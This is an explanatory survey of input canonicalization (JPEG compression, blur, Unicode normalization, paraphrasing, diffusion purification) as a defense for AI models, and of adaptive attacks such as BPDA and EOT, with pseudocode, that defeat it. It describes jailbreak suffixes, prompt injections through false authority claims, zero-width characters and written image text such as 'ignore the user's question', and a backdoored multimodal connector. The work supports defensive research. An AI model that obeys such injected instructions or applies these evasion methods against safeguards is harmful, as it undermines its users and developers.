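# Input canonicalization as a defense for text, image and audio models

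## What is input canonicalization, and why might it stop an attack?

Input canonicalization is a defense that converts each input to a standard or simplified form before a machine-learning model processes it. For example, a defender might apply JPEG compression to an image, Unicode normalization to text (which replaces variant encodings of a character with a standard one), or resampling to a recording (which changes the number of sound measurements per second). The defender hopes the conversion will disrupt attacks that depend on the input's exact form while preserving its content.

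### Origin in computer security

The term comes from computer security, where one file can have many names. Suppose a web server lets visitors read anything in the folder /public, and checks that each requested path begins with that name. The request /public/../private passes the check, but the operating system interprets the two dots as "go up one folder" and opens /private. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes this mistake as validating an input before canonicalizing it. The remedy is to resolve the path to its standard form before checking it. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University gives similar advice for file names in general, because names in standard form are easier to compare, but notes that the standard form varies between operating systems.

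Deleting the dots wherever they appear fails as a defense. MITRE's *CWE-22* explains that when a filter makes a single pass, the characters on either side of a deleted piece can join to form the same forbidden sequence again. A canonicalizing function determines where the path leads, so it doesn't rely on guesses about which patterns look dangerous.

Canonicalization is easier for file systems than for AI models. An operating system can compute the one place a path leads to, but nobody has a rule for which of a million nearly identical photographs of a dog is the standard one, or for exactly when two sentences mean the same thing.

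### The same idea in front of a model

In machine learning, the defender applies a transformation T to each input x, so that the model f receives T(x) instead of x. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write many such defenses for image classifiers as f(g(x)), where g is the transformation and g(x) ≈ x, meaning the transformed image should look much like the original. The model f is already trained and needs no retraining.

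Defenders have tried input canonicalization against several kinds of attack. One is the adversarial perturbation, a small change to an input, usually found by optimization, that makes a model behave as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker might shift each pixel of a dog photograph by at most 8 steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, so that a classifier labels it a toaster even though a person still sees the same dog.

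A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) studies a jailbreak in which an optimizer adds a suffix of 20 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model reads text) to a harmful request. The suffix looks like gibberish, but it gets the chat model Vicuna to start writing a plan for breaking into a secure network. Vicuna nearly always refuses this type of request without the suffix.

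In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that a model processes, to override what its user asked for. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes indirect prompt injection from jailbreaking by what the attacker controls. An indirect injection comes through a document or web page that the system will read, while in a jailbreak the attacker is the user typing the prompt. For example, in *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) attacked Laya, an open model that sorts texts such as support tickets into categories. A customer can often get Laya to choose a particular category by adding a sentence claiming that a senior reviewer has already confirmed it.

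### Surface-form attacks and content attacks

For canonicalization, whether an attack works through form or through meaning matters more than these names. A surface-form attack depends on exact pixels, audio samples, characters or tokens. The gibberish suffix is an example. If another model rewords the prompt, the suffix tends to disappear, and Vicuna can then refuse the bare request that remains. A content attack works through what the input says, as the false claim about the senior reviewer does. That claim survives any faithful rewording, because a rewording that dropped it would also drop true statements of the same kind.

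Khan and P tested both kinds of attack on Laya. Adding sentences that claimed authority or consensus made the released model choose the attacker's answer on 62.5% of the items it otherwise got right. Inserting an invisible zero-width space after every character, with no added instruction, eliminated 72% of a fine-tuned version's correct answers. Stripping invisible characters would undo the second attack but not the first.

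The division also appears in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which sorts successful attacks on layered defenses into four classes. Three of them disguise a request as program code, as numbers that stand for text, or as fragments of words that the model reassembles. The paper prescribes input normalization for these. In the fourth class, the attacker persuades the model that the request is part of a legitimate test, and the paper prescribes isolating the context. A three-layer defense cut attack success from about 90% to between 15% and 25% on data from a 2024 attack competition, but that result covers all the layers together, so it doesn't show how much normalization contributed.

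Canonicalization exposes a disguised harmful request by decoding it, but a filter or the model's own refusal training still has to catch it.

### The condition for success

Let x be the clean input and x′ a version that an attacker has changed. The defense succeeds if the canonicalizer T gives nearly the same output for both, T(x′) ≈ T(x), for every x′ the attacker may choose, and if T(x) keeps the information the task needs.

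Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) call these two demands stability and fidelity in *Robust Encodings*, and point out that they compete. Turning every sentence into the same symbol would be perfectly stable but useless, and changing nothing would give perfect fidelity but keep the attack. The conflict is direct for content attacks, because a ticket with the false claim differs in meaning from a ticket without it, and a transformation that merges them discards information that the task may need.

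A further difficulty is that T(x′) ≈ T(x) is weaker than exact equality. If the two were equal, the model would receive the same input both times, so its fragility wouldn't matter. When they are only close, some difference remains, and attackers search for small differences that change a model's answer.

Jones and colleagues tried, as far as they could, to make clean and attacked inputs identical after transformation, in the limited case of typos. Their attacker may make one typo in each word of a sentence. If each word allows 20 typos, a ten-word sentence has 21^10 versions, more than 16 trillion, which is too many to test. Their transformation groups words that share a possible typo. For example, "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut", so the most stable grouping gives them the same symbol. A classifier then learns from the symbols instead of the words. Since each word can now turn into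 only a few symbols, the researchers could compute the exact worst case. Averaged over six language tasks, their best system stayed correct under every permitted combination of typos on 71.3% of examples. An earlier defense that corrected typos before classification was correct on only 35.3%, even though it faced just one simple attack.

The last comparison is more lopsided than it looks because the typo corrector's 35.3% is its accuracy under one particular attack. Let B(x) be the set of all changed versions of an input x that the attacker may use, and let y be the right answer. Robust accuracy counts an example as correct only if the model answers y for every x′ in B(x). Accuracy under a particular attack checks a single x′ per example, so it is always at least as high as robust accuracy. The typo corrector's robust accuracy may therefore be well below 35.3%.

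A defender who finds a transformation that removes one known attack learns little about whether it will stop others. Khan and P tested this with a sanitizer, a program that rewrites suspicious text. They designed it around four families of attack and froze its code before running any others. On their fine-tuned model, it cut the success of the attacks it was built from by 72%, but that of unseen sentence attacks by only 27%. They then let an attacker try 34 unseen strings on each item. A single string succeeded 18% of the time on average, and choosing the best of the 34 for each item was enough to raise that to 84%. The items were synthetic and the attacker could see the model's output probabilities, so the 84% figure does not predict how often attacks would succeed against a deployed product.

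### Strict canonicalization and its looser relatives

In the broad sense, input canonicalization covers all the very different transformations that researchers often call "preprocessing". In the strict sense, a canonicalization is deterministic and leaves its own output unchanged: T(T(x)) = T(x). Examples include resolving a file path and applying the Unicode normalization form NFKC, which turns full-width letters into ordinary ones. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an extreme case for robots that follow written instructions. A preprocessor replaces whatever the user typed with the nearest entry in a list of validated commands, so "place the bowl onto the stove carefully" becomes "put the bowl on the stove". An attacker can then at worst trigger the wrong command from the list, but the robot can't follow any instruction that isn't on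 it.

Lossy compression, such as JPEG, is usually deterministic too, but it discards detail without grouping inputs by meaning, and compressing an image a second time may change it again. Random transformations give a different result on each run. Jain and colleagues, for example, made a tokenizer randomly skip some of the steps that join characters into tokens, so the model received the same text split in different ways. Generative rewriting uses another model to paraphrase a text or rebuild an image so that it resembles clean data (for images, researchers call this purification). That second model can make mistakes, and an attacker can target it.

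A strict canonicalization can still fail the success condition. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu et al., 2017) proposed reducing the color depth of images, on the reasoning that classifiers don't need 256 levels of gray per pixel and the extra levels give attackers more room. Suppose the 256 values are reduced to 8 levels, each covering 32 of them. If an attacker changes a pixel from 40 to 44, it stays in the same level and the change disappears. If the attacker changes a pixel from 63 to 64, it moves to the next level, so a change of one step becomes a change of a whole level. An attacker who aims at these boundaries can therefore get through, even though the operation is deterministic and applying it a second time changes nothing.

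The table lists the main transformations in each medium.

| Medium | Transformation | What it discards | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Color-depth reduction | Fine differences in pixel value, and with them most small changes spread over many pixels | Shapes and coarse shading |
| Image | Median smoothing | Isolated odd pixels, and with them large changes to a few pixels | Larger regions and most edges |
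| Image | JPEG compression | Fine detail that people barely notice | The overall picture |
| Image | Downscaling | Detail finer than the new pixel grid | Layout and large objects |
| Image | Purification | The original fine detail, which a generative model replaces | The scene, if the model rebuilds it correctly |
| Text | Unicode normalization (NFKC) | Differences between variant encodings, such as full-width letters | The wording, and also look-alike letters from other alphabets |
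| Text | Retokenization | The usual boundaries between tokens | Every character |
| Text | Paraphrasing | Exact wording and meaningless strings | The meaning, including any false or malicious instruction |
| Text | Mapping to a fixed list of commands | Everything except the nearest command | The choice of command |
| Audio | Resampling to a lower rate | Frequencies above half the new rate | Lower frequencies, which carry most of speech |
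| Audio | Lossy compression such as MP3 | Sound that the encoder treats as inaudible | What listeners notice |

### What the attacker knows, and whether the attack adapts

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker is anywhere in between. A black-box attacker may only be able to send queries and see the outputs. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, divide the black-box case further, because an attacker who sees the model's probabilities learns much more from each query than one who sees only the final text.

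An attacker may know the model but not the transformation applied to its input, or the transformation but not the model. A company's private paraphrasing model is harder to copy than JPEG compression, which anyone can run. For random transformations, Athalye and colleagues assume that a white-box attacker knows the distribution of possible draws but not the specific draw the system will make.

Jain and colleagues argue that the sensible target for language models is gray-box robustness, meaning robustness to attackers who have only partial knowledge of the system. Companies keep their parameters secret, and anyone who has a model's parameters can remove its refusals by further training instead of using a jailbreak. This argument is persuasive for jailbreaks but applies poorly to prompt injection, where the attacker wants to steer somebody else's copy of the model and cannot retrain it, even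 if they can download and study the same parameters.

Attacks also differ in whether they take the defense into account. In a static attack, the attacker builds the input without considering the defense and then runs it against the defense. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimizes the input with the defense in place. An adaptive attacker doesn't need white-box access, because observing which queries get through T is often enough.

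Feature squeezing can do well against static attacks but fail when attackers adapt to it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) recounts that a simple detector, which compared a classifier's answers on an original image and a smoothed copy, identified static attacks with 98.80% accuracy on handwritten digits and 87.50% on small color photographs. The same paper also showed that an adaptive attacker can construct images that still fool the classifier after color-depth reduction and after smoothing. Many transformations have no useful gradient for an attacker to follow, but attackers have standard ways around that.

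The same pattern appears beyond images and preprocessing. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defenses for language models, ranging from prompt wording to adversarial training. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Two defenses based on prompt wording let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's static attacks but more than 95% of adaptive attacks.

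Researchers disagree about the value of a defense that only makes attacks require more computation. Jain and colleagues noted in 2023 that optimizing an attack on a language model took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacking an image classifier, and concluded that raising this requirement further has real value. Nasr and colleagues reply, in effect, that a defense is not secure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in a day. Their results also weaken the argument for raising the requirement. They agree that gradient-based optimizers for text remain slow and unreliable, but they got past defenses without them, using reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and more than 500 human participants.

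### Reading attack success rates

Most of these studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, as each study defines it. Khan and P calculate it over the items that the model gets right without an attack, while Jain and colleagues calculate it over a set of harmful requests. These rates measure different things, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly comparisons can go wrong.

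Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. For the 89% figure, the study counted a request as a success if any of 392 sampled answers was harmful. The 31% figure was based on one answer per request. If a single try works with probability p, at least one of K independent tries works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is 98% for p = 0.01 and K = 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, to a version of Llama 2 set to answer very randomly. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests.

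The measured success rate also depends on which requests are tested. In one analysis, only one of ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activities in a widely used test set had an answer that would clearly break the provider's rules. The judge, usually another model that decides whether an answer is harmful, also makes different errors on different systems. In a worked example, two systems with the same true success rate of 50% are measured at 46% and 60%, although the judge is 80% accurate on both.

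Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures may not be comparable across defenses, because they followed each original paper's test procedure. The safest comparison is therefore within one study that tests the same model with and without the transformation, using the same requests, number of tries and judge. Even then, a transformation that changes the style of the model's answers may also change the judge's error rate.

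## Do JPEG compression and resizing stop adversarial images?

JPEG compression and resizing stop many adversarial images whose makers did not plan for them. They rarely stop an attacker who runs the same transformation while optimizing the image, and they do little against large visible patterns or written text. Both transformations take little compute. Researchers have tested JPEG as a defense since at least 2016.

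### How JPEG discards detail

JPEG makes image files smaller by storing fine detail less precisely than coarse shapes. The encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two color values. Because people see fine color detail poorly, many encoders then average the color values over groups of four pixels. This averaging already removes some perturbations, such as a pattern that makes neighboring pixels alternately redder and greener.

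The encoder next cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. The DCT rewrites the 64 pixel values as a sum of 64 fixed wave patterns, which range from a uniform block to something like a fine checkerboard. Let p(x, y) be the pixel value in column x and row y, after subtracting 128 to center the values around zero. The amount of each pattern in the block is its coefficient:

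F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ p(x, y) cos[(2x + 1)uπ/16] cos[(2y + 1)vπ/16]

Here x, y, u and v all run from 0 to 7, C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for all other values. Low values of u and v stand for gradual changes across the block, and high values stand for fine detail. The DCT is reversible, so it loses no information by itself.

The loss comes from rounding. The encoder divides each coefficient by a number from an 8×8 quantization table and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies by the same number and reverses the DCT. If the number is 16, a coefficient of 7 becomes 7/16 = 0.44, which rounds to 0 and stays 0 after decoding. A coefficient of 9 becomes 9/16 = 0.56, which rounds to 1 and comes back as 16.

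When JPEG rounds a coefficient to the nearest multiple of 16, an attacker's change from 3 to 7 disappears because both values round to 0. A change from 7 to 9 grows from 2 to 16 because 7 rounds to 0 and 9 rounds to 16. Rounding therefore erases some small changes and enlarges others, as color-depth reduction does with pixel values.

The step sizes depend on the pattern and on the quality setting. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, the steps range from 10 for gradual changes to 121 for fine detail. In the common libjpeg software, quality 50 uses that table unchanged, quality 75 halves the steps, and quality 10 multiplies them by five.

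JPEG works against careless attacks because rounding removes most of their fine noise. Suppose an attacker may change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps, and does so in a noise-like pattern of increases and decreases. The DCT preserves the sum of the squared values, so the pattern moves each of the 64 coefficients by about 8 on average. At quality 50, a fine-detail coefficient near zero has to move by about 50 to survive rounding.

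A careful attacker can choose a perturbation within the same limit that survives JPEG compression. The wave pattern with u = v = 4 has equal strength at every pixel, so changing each pixel by 8 intensity levels along this pattern moves its coefficient by 64. At quality 50, the quantization step for this coefficient is 68. If the coefficient starts at 0, compression rounds it from 64 to 68, which makes the perturbation slightly stronger.

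### Resizing, cropping and blur

Resizing usually computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones. If an attacker adds 8 to one pixel and subtracts 8 from the next, halving the width of the image can cancel the two changes, but a change that adds 8 across a whole region survives. Gaussian blur also averages neighboring pixels, giving closer pixels more weight, and a parameter σ sets how far the averaging reaches.

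Cropping an image and enlarging the crop shifts and stretches the perturbation, so it may no longer line up with the features it was meant to disturb. Reducing color depth rounds the pixel values.

Blur and ordinary resizing are smooth operations, so a small change in the input produces a proportionally small change in the output, which an attacker can calculate directly. The rounding in JPEG and color-depth reduction seems to prevent this calculation, and the defenses of 2017 and 2018 relied heavily on that apparent obstacle.

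### The first defenses

Many early tests used an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes a gradient, which shows for each pixel whether a higher value would increase or decrease the classifier's loss, a measure of its error on the correct label. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y))

Here ℓ is the loss, y is the correct label and ∇ₓ ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. FGSM takes a single step, while stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time.

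Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, noted that nearly all image-classification datasets consist of JPEG files, and tested whether compressing an FGSM image again would undo the attack. This often restored much of the lost accuracy when the perturbation was small, but was not enough for larger ones. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) concluded more optimistically, from preliminary tests, that JPEG compression could dramatically reduce the effect of attacks, especially in ensembles.

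The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) listed two objections to JPEG compression as a defense. Heavy compression lowers accuracy on clean images, while light compression often fails to remove the perturbation. Shin and Song had also already demonstrated adversarial images that still fool a model after JPEG compression.

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five transformations on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Three were simple:

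- JPEG compression at quality 75.
- Reduction of the color depth to 3 bits, or 8 levels.
- Cropping, in which they took 30 random crops of 90×90 pixels from a 224×224 image, enlarged each one to full size and averaged the classifier's predictions.

The fourth, total variance minimization, randomly discards half of the pixel values and looks for the smoothest image z that agrees with the rest:

minimize ‖m ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

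The mask m is 1 for values the defender keeps and 0 for the others, so the first term measures how much z differs from the kept values. TV(z) adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, and λ sets how much smoothness matters. Small isolated perturbations make an image less smooth, so the minimization tends to remove them.

The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from a database of one million 5×5 patches cut from clean images. The defender replaces each patch of the input with one of the most similar clean patches, chosen at random from the ten closest in some experiments. Every pixel in the result therefore comes from a clean image. Purification with diffusion models later used a similar idea, with a learned generator in place of the patch database.

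Without a transformation, most of the attacks Guo and colleagues tried nearly always succeeded against a classifier that gets 76% of clean images right. Averaging over random crops raised accuracy under attack to 40–60%, and total variance minimization and quilting raised it to 30–40%. The defenses worked better when they also trained the classifier on transformed images. For the smallest perturbations they considered, the strongest defenses kept accuracy above 60%.

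The attacker in the main test knew the classifier's parameters but did not know that the images would be transformed. Guo and colleagues call this a gray-box attack, and it is also static. They argued that even an attacker who knew about the transformations would find their best defenses hard to get around, because the transformations are random and have no usable gradient.

Another defense from the same period relied on randomness alone. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2018), Cihang Xie and colleagues enlarged a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then placed it at a random position in a 331×331 frame padded with zeros, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. According to Athalye and colleagues, the strongest attack Xie's team tried was optimized against a small, fixed set of these combinations, and the classifier still got 32.8%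 of the images it had originally classified correctly right. Xie's team dismissed an attack on a much larger set as "computationally impossible".

### Getting a gradient through the rounding

An attacker who takes many small gradient steps needs to know how a slight change in each pixel affects the model's answer. JPEG's rounding hides this. With a quantization step of 16, coefficients of 7 and 7.1 both become 0, so the change has no measured effect. The gradient is zero at almost every other value too, so an attacker who follows it never changes the image.

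Athalye and colleagues call this a shattered gradient, and they developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around it. To compute a gradient, software first runs the system forward to get an answer and then works backward through each operation to find how every pixel contributed. With BPDA, the attacker runs the real transformation on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth substitute on the backward pass. The simplest substitute for JPEG is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This is reasonable because a compressed image looks much like the original. If T is the transformation and f is the model, the approximation is

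∇ₓ f(T(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = T(x)

In outline, the attack looks like this:

```
x' = x
repeat:
    z  = T(x')                    # run the real transformation
    g  = gradient of the loss at z, through the model only
    x' = x' + small step * sign(g)
    x' = nearest image within the allowed distance of x
```

Suppose a coefficient is now 5, which JPEG rounds to 0, and the attack would work if JPEG produced 16 instead. The gradient at that point indicates that a larger value would help, so the attacker raises the coefficient to 6, then 7, then 8.1. The model still receives 0 until the coefficient crosses 8 and JPEG rounds it to 16. The approximation gave the attacker the right direction even though it mispredicted the effect of each step.

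The attacker has to use the real transformation on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both the forward and backward passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defense and useless against another. BPDA also tends to need more iterations than an ordinary attack because each step is slightly inaccurate.

Attackers can also use substitutes other than the identity function. A defense called thermometer encoding replaced each pixel value with a row of yes-or-no values showing whether it exceeds 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. Because this output doesn't resemble a pixel, Athalye and colleagues substituted a smooth ramp for each hard threshold.

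The defense's designers measured 50% accuracy on small color photographs under their own attack. BPDA reduced this to 0% with the same perturbation size. When the classifier was also trained on adversarial images, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, which is worse than the same kind of training achieves without the encoding. The designers had trained against their own weaker attack, so the model had not learned to resist a stronger one.

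### Attacking random transformations

Randomness creates a different problem for the attacker, because a perturbation that works for one crop may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) solves it by optimizing the average effect over all the draws the defender might make. If the defender draws a transformation t from a distribution D, an attacker who wants a wrong answer maximizes

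E_{t∼D}[ℓ(f(t(x′)), y)]

The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from a sample:

```
repeat:
    for i = 1 to k:
        t   = a fresh random draw of the transformation
        g_i = gradient of the loss on t(x')
    g  = average of g_1, ..., g_k
    x' = x' + small step * sign(g), within the allowed distance of x
```

An attacker doesn't need to try all 12,528 combinations of size and position at every step, because a small random sample can be enough. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step gave useful gradients against a different randomized defense, which switches off random parts of the network. Drawing new combinations at each step also fixes the weakness in the attack by Xie's team, which used a fixed set of combinations and produced perturbations that fitted that set too closely and failed on others.

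EOT multiplies the attacker's computation by roughly k. Athalye and colleagues do not count this as protection, because in their view slowing an attack from one second to ten does not make a defense more robust.

They matched these methods to the defenses as follows.

| Defense | What hinders the attacker | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Rounding | BPDA |
| Color-depth reduction | Rounding | BPDA |
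| Cropping and rescaling | Randomness | EOT |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | EOT |
| Total variance minimization | Randomness and no usable gradient | EOT with BPDA |
| Image quilting | Randomness and no usable gradient | EOT with BPDA |

An attack on the strongest of the five defenses from Guo and colleagues cut accuracy from over 60% to 0%, at the smallest perturbation size in the original tests. It also made the classifier give the attacker's chosen label every time, which is harder than causing just any wrong answer. An attack on random resizing and padding cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% without changing any pixel value by more than about 8 steps out of 256. That attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws.

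These were white-box attacks, and Athalye and colleagues accept that quilting may defend better against an attacker who lacks complete information about the quilting process.

Athalye and colleagues also describe signs that a defense has hidden the gradient without making the model more robust. An attacker with only query access may do better than one with full knowledge of the model, or random guessing may find adversarial images when gradient steps find none. Success may also stop rising as the attacker is allowed larger changes, even though an attacker with no limit on the changes should always succeed. Seven of the nine defenses they examined from a leading 2018 conference relied on hidden gradients. They defeated six of these completely and one partially.

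### Adaptive attacks on multimodal models

Many recent attacks target models that process images together with text. These models differ greatly from the classifiers of 2018, but rounding and blur pose the same problem for attackers, who can solve it with the same methods.

*Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) tested PandaGPT, an open model that accepts images, audio and text. Its connector is a small network that converts an image encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The attacker first publishes a poisoned connector, trained so that one small region of its output space makes the model reply "This is a backdoor". After a developer builds that connector into a product, the attacker alters the pixels of an ordinary image by at most 32 steps out of 255 until the connector maps the image into that region.

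Wang and colleagues ran a static and an adaptive version of the attack against each defense. The adaptive version used a smooth approximation of JPEG, exact gradients for blur, and the identity function in place of rounding for color depth.

| Transformation | Setting | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75 | 0% | 93.0% |
| JPEG compression | Quality 50 | 0% | 88.5% |
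| JPEG compression | Quality 30 | 0% | 82.5% |
| Gaussian blur | σ = 0.5 | 29.5% | 98.0% |
| Gaussian blur | σ = 1.0 | 0% | 97.5% |
| Gaussian blur | σ = 1.5 | 0% | 97.0% |
| Color-depth reduction | 6 bits | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Color-depth reduction | 5 bits | 82.0% | 98.8% |
| Color-depth reduction | 4 bits | 0% | 99.0% |

JPEG compression at quality 75 stopped only 7% of attacks in the adaptive test, although the static results alone would suggest that it is a complete defense. Stronger compression made attacks harder, but more than four in five still succeeded at quality 30. Blur and color-depth reduction had almost no effect on the adaptive attacker.

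The static results for color depth are consistent with how rounding works. With 6 bits, each level is 4 steps wide, so a change of 32 steps crosses eight levels and most of the perturbation remains. With 4 bits, each level is 16 steps wide, so rounding distorts the perturbation much more.

All of the results in the table come from the poisoned connector, which is easier to attack than a clean one, so they are less informative about ordinary models. In the same study, with no defense, images optimized against the poisoned connector produced the target phrase 99.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for a clean connector. Adaptive attacks on a clean model might also regain less of the success they lose to compression.

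### Static attacks on multimodal models

Other 2026 studies tested transformations only against static attacks, and some of their results look very good for the defender. In *Seeing No Evil*, Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) optimized an image to make a vision-language model answer many different harmful requests. On a set of 100 requests, the attack succeeded 92% of the time against the open model Qwen-VL. JPEG compression reduced the success rate to 6% at both quality 90 and quality 50. Blurring over 3×3 pixels reduced it to 9%, and shrinking the image by a tenth and then restoring its size reduced it to 10%.

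The image was also sensitive to changes that remove little detail, so these drops don't show that compression is especially good at removing attacks. Lowering brightness and contrast by 10% cut the success rate to 16%, though raising them by 10% left it at 85% and mild random noise left it at 91%. Li and colleagues had not optimized the image to withstand any of these changes. An attacker who did so with the methods above might well restore much of the lost success.

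In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that compression left more of their attack intact. Their perturbed images make a model carry out the attacker's task instead of the one in the user's text. They optimized the images on a version of MiniGPT-4, an open model, and tested them on that model and four others.

Without a defense, the attack on everyday photographs succeeded at least 90% of the time on all five models. JPEG compression cut the success rate to between 5% and 13%. After compression, the attack still succeeded 16% to 20% of the time on a second set of photographs and 6% to 25% of the time on images containing text. With random resizing and padding, success rates across the three sets ranged from 4% to 39%.

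The perturbation partly survived, possibly because Yang and colleagues penalized fine-grained changes during optimization. They did this to make the perturbation harder to see, but the penalty also leaves less fine detail for JPEG to discard.

Image transformations did almost nothing to stop an attack on robot-control models. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenVLA and π0-FAST, two models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The attacker places a visible patch in the camera's view to make the robot perform a chosen action, such as staying still. After JPEG compression at quality 10, which visibly damages a picture, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time on OpenVLA and 100% on π0-FAST. After color-depth reduction or added noise, it succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

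This success rate counts every failed task, whatever the cause. The robots already failed 23% and 14% of their tasks without any patch, and heavy compression may cause some failures too. Han and colleagues therefore also measured how often the robot carried out the attacker's chosen action. That rate stayed close to its level without a defense, and it dropped most on OpenVLA under the harshest JPEG and color-depth settings.

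The patch probably survives for two reasons. First, the attacker can choose any pixel values inside it instead of only shifting existing values slightly, so the patch's coefficients can be much larger than JPEG's step sizes. In one test, a patch covering 2% of the image succeeded in 77% of attempts, and one covering 5% succeeded in 99%. Second, the attacker optimized a single patch over many camera frames, robot positions and instructions. This resembles EOT, and a patch that works across all of these is likely to tolerate some compression too.

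The attack also worked outside simulation. When Han and colleagues put a printed patch in front of a real robot arm's camera, the arm stopped moving a slice of bread toward a basket, then resumed when they removed the patch. Printing, lighting and the camera had altered the patch before any digital defense could act on it.

### Why written text survives

An attacker who can put visible content in an image may not need a perturbation, because they can write an instruction in the image, such as "ignore the user's question" in a screenshot. Canonicalization is a poor defense against this because JPEG compression and ordinary resizing are designed to keep images recognizable to people, including any legible text.

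In an 8×8 block where the black stroke of a letter meets a white background halfway across, the DCT coefficient for a single change from left to right has a magnitude of about 924. Its step size in the example brightness table is 11 at quality 50 and 55 at quality 10. Even at quality 10, the coefficient is rounded to 935, so the edge is nearly unchanged. The noise-like perturbation described earlier moves each coefficient by only about 8, so it is unlikely to survive the same setting.

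The other transformations fail for similar reasons. Blur softens the edges of letters but leaves them readable if the strokes are several pixels wide. Reducing color depth, even to two levels, keeps black and white distinct. Cropping removes an instruction only if it lies outside the crop. Shrinking an image can make tiny letters illegible, but the attacker can write larger ones or craft an image whose hidden text appears only after it is shrunk.

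Instructions written in an image are content attacks, because the model reads the same words a person would. A transformation strong enough to erase them would also erase the text in street signs, invoices and ordinary screenshots, which many users want the model to read.

Even when visible text survives the transformation, the model may not follow it. Yang and colleagues included a visible-text attack for comparison, and with no defense in place it succeeded less than 10% of the time on every model and set of images they tried, even though their prompt asked the model to describe the text in the image. They tested mostly older open models, and a model that reads text better might also follow it more often. In either case, compression leaves the instructions intact, so the user's protection depends on how the model treats them.

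## Does rebuilding the input with a diffusion model work better?

Rebuilding an image with a diffusion model stops more adversarial images than JPEG compression does, including some from attackers who know about the defense. But the defense is much weaker than the first results suggested. DiffPure, the best-known version, had about 70% accuracy under attack in early tests on a common benchmark. Better attacks reduced that to about 46%, or to 17% if a single error among ten purified copies counts as a success for the attacker. A perturbation made of gradual changes reduced accuracy almost to zero.

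### Projecting an image onto clean-looking data

Purification assumes that clean-looking images form a thin surface within the space of possible pixel values, and that an adversarial perturbation pushes an image slightly off it. A generative model learns the surface from clean data, and the purifier moves each input to a nearby point on it, a step called projection.

PixelDefend, one of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked in 2018, uses a model that estimates how probable an image is. Its designers argued that adversarial images mostly have low probability, so PixelDefend searches for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten categories, against changes of up to 8 steps per pixel.

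PixelDefend dismissed attacks that compute gradients through the whole purifier as impractical. The purifier runs its network many times, feeding each output into the next run, so the gradient is a product of many factors and tends to shrink toward zero or grow extremely large. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem with BPDA, replacing the purifier with the identity function when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 9%. They also found that putting PixelDefend in front of a classifier that had undergone adversarial training (training on adversarial images) made it no more robust.

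Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers z into an image. For each input x, the defender searches for the z that makes G(z) as close as possible to x, then gives the classifier G(z) instead of x. When the designers tested it on handwritten digits, their own attack fooled the strongest model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Such a low success rate is one sign of a hidden gradient.

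### Adversarial images that the generator could have made

Projection can fail even if the projector is perfect. Athalye and colleagues searched directly among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce, looking for one that is close to x but that the classifier f gets wrong:

minimize ‖G(z) − x‖² − c · ℓ(f(G(z)), y)

As before, ℓ is the classifier's loss on the correct label y, and c sets how much the attacker values a wrong answer over a small change. The search always succeeded and took less than a minute per image. The average distortion was less than 1.5 times that needed to fool an undefended classifier.

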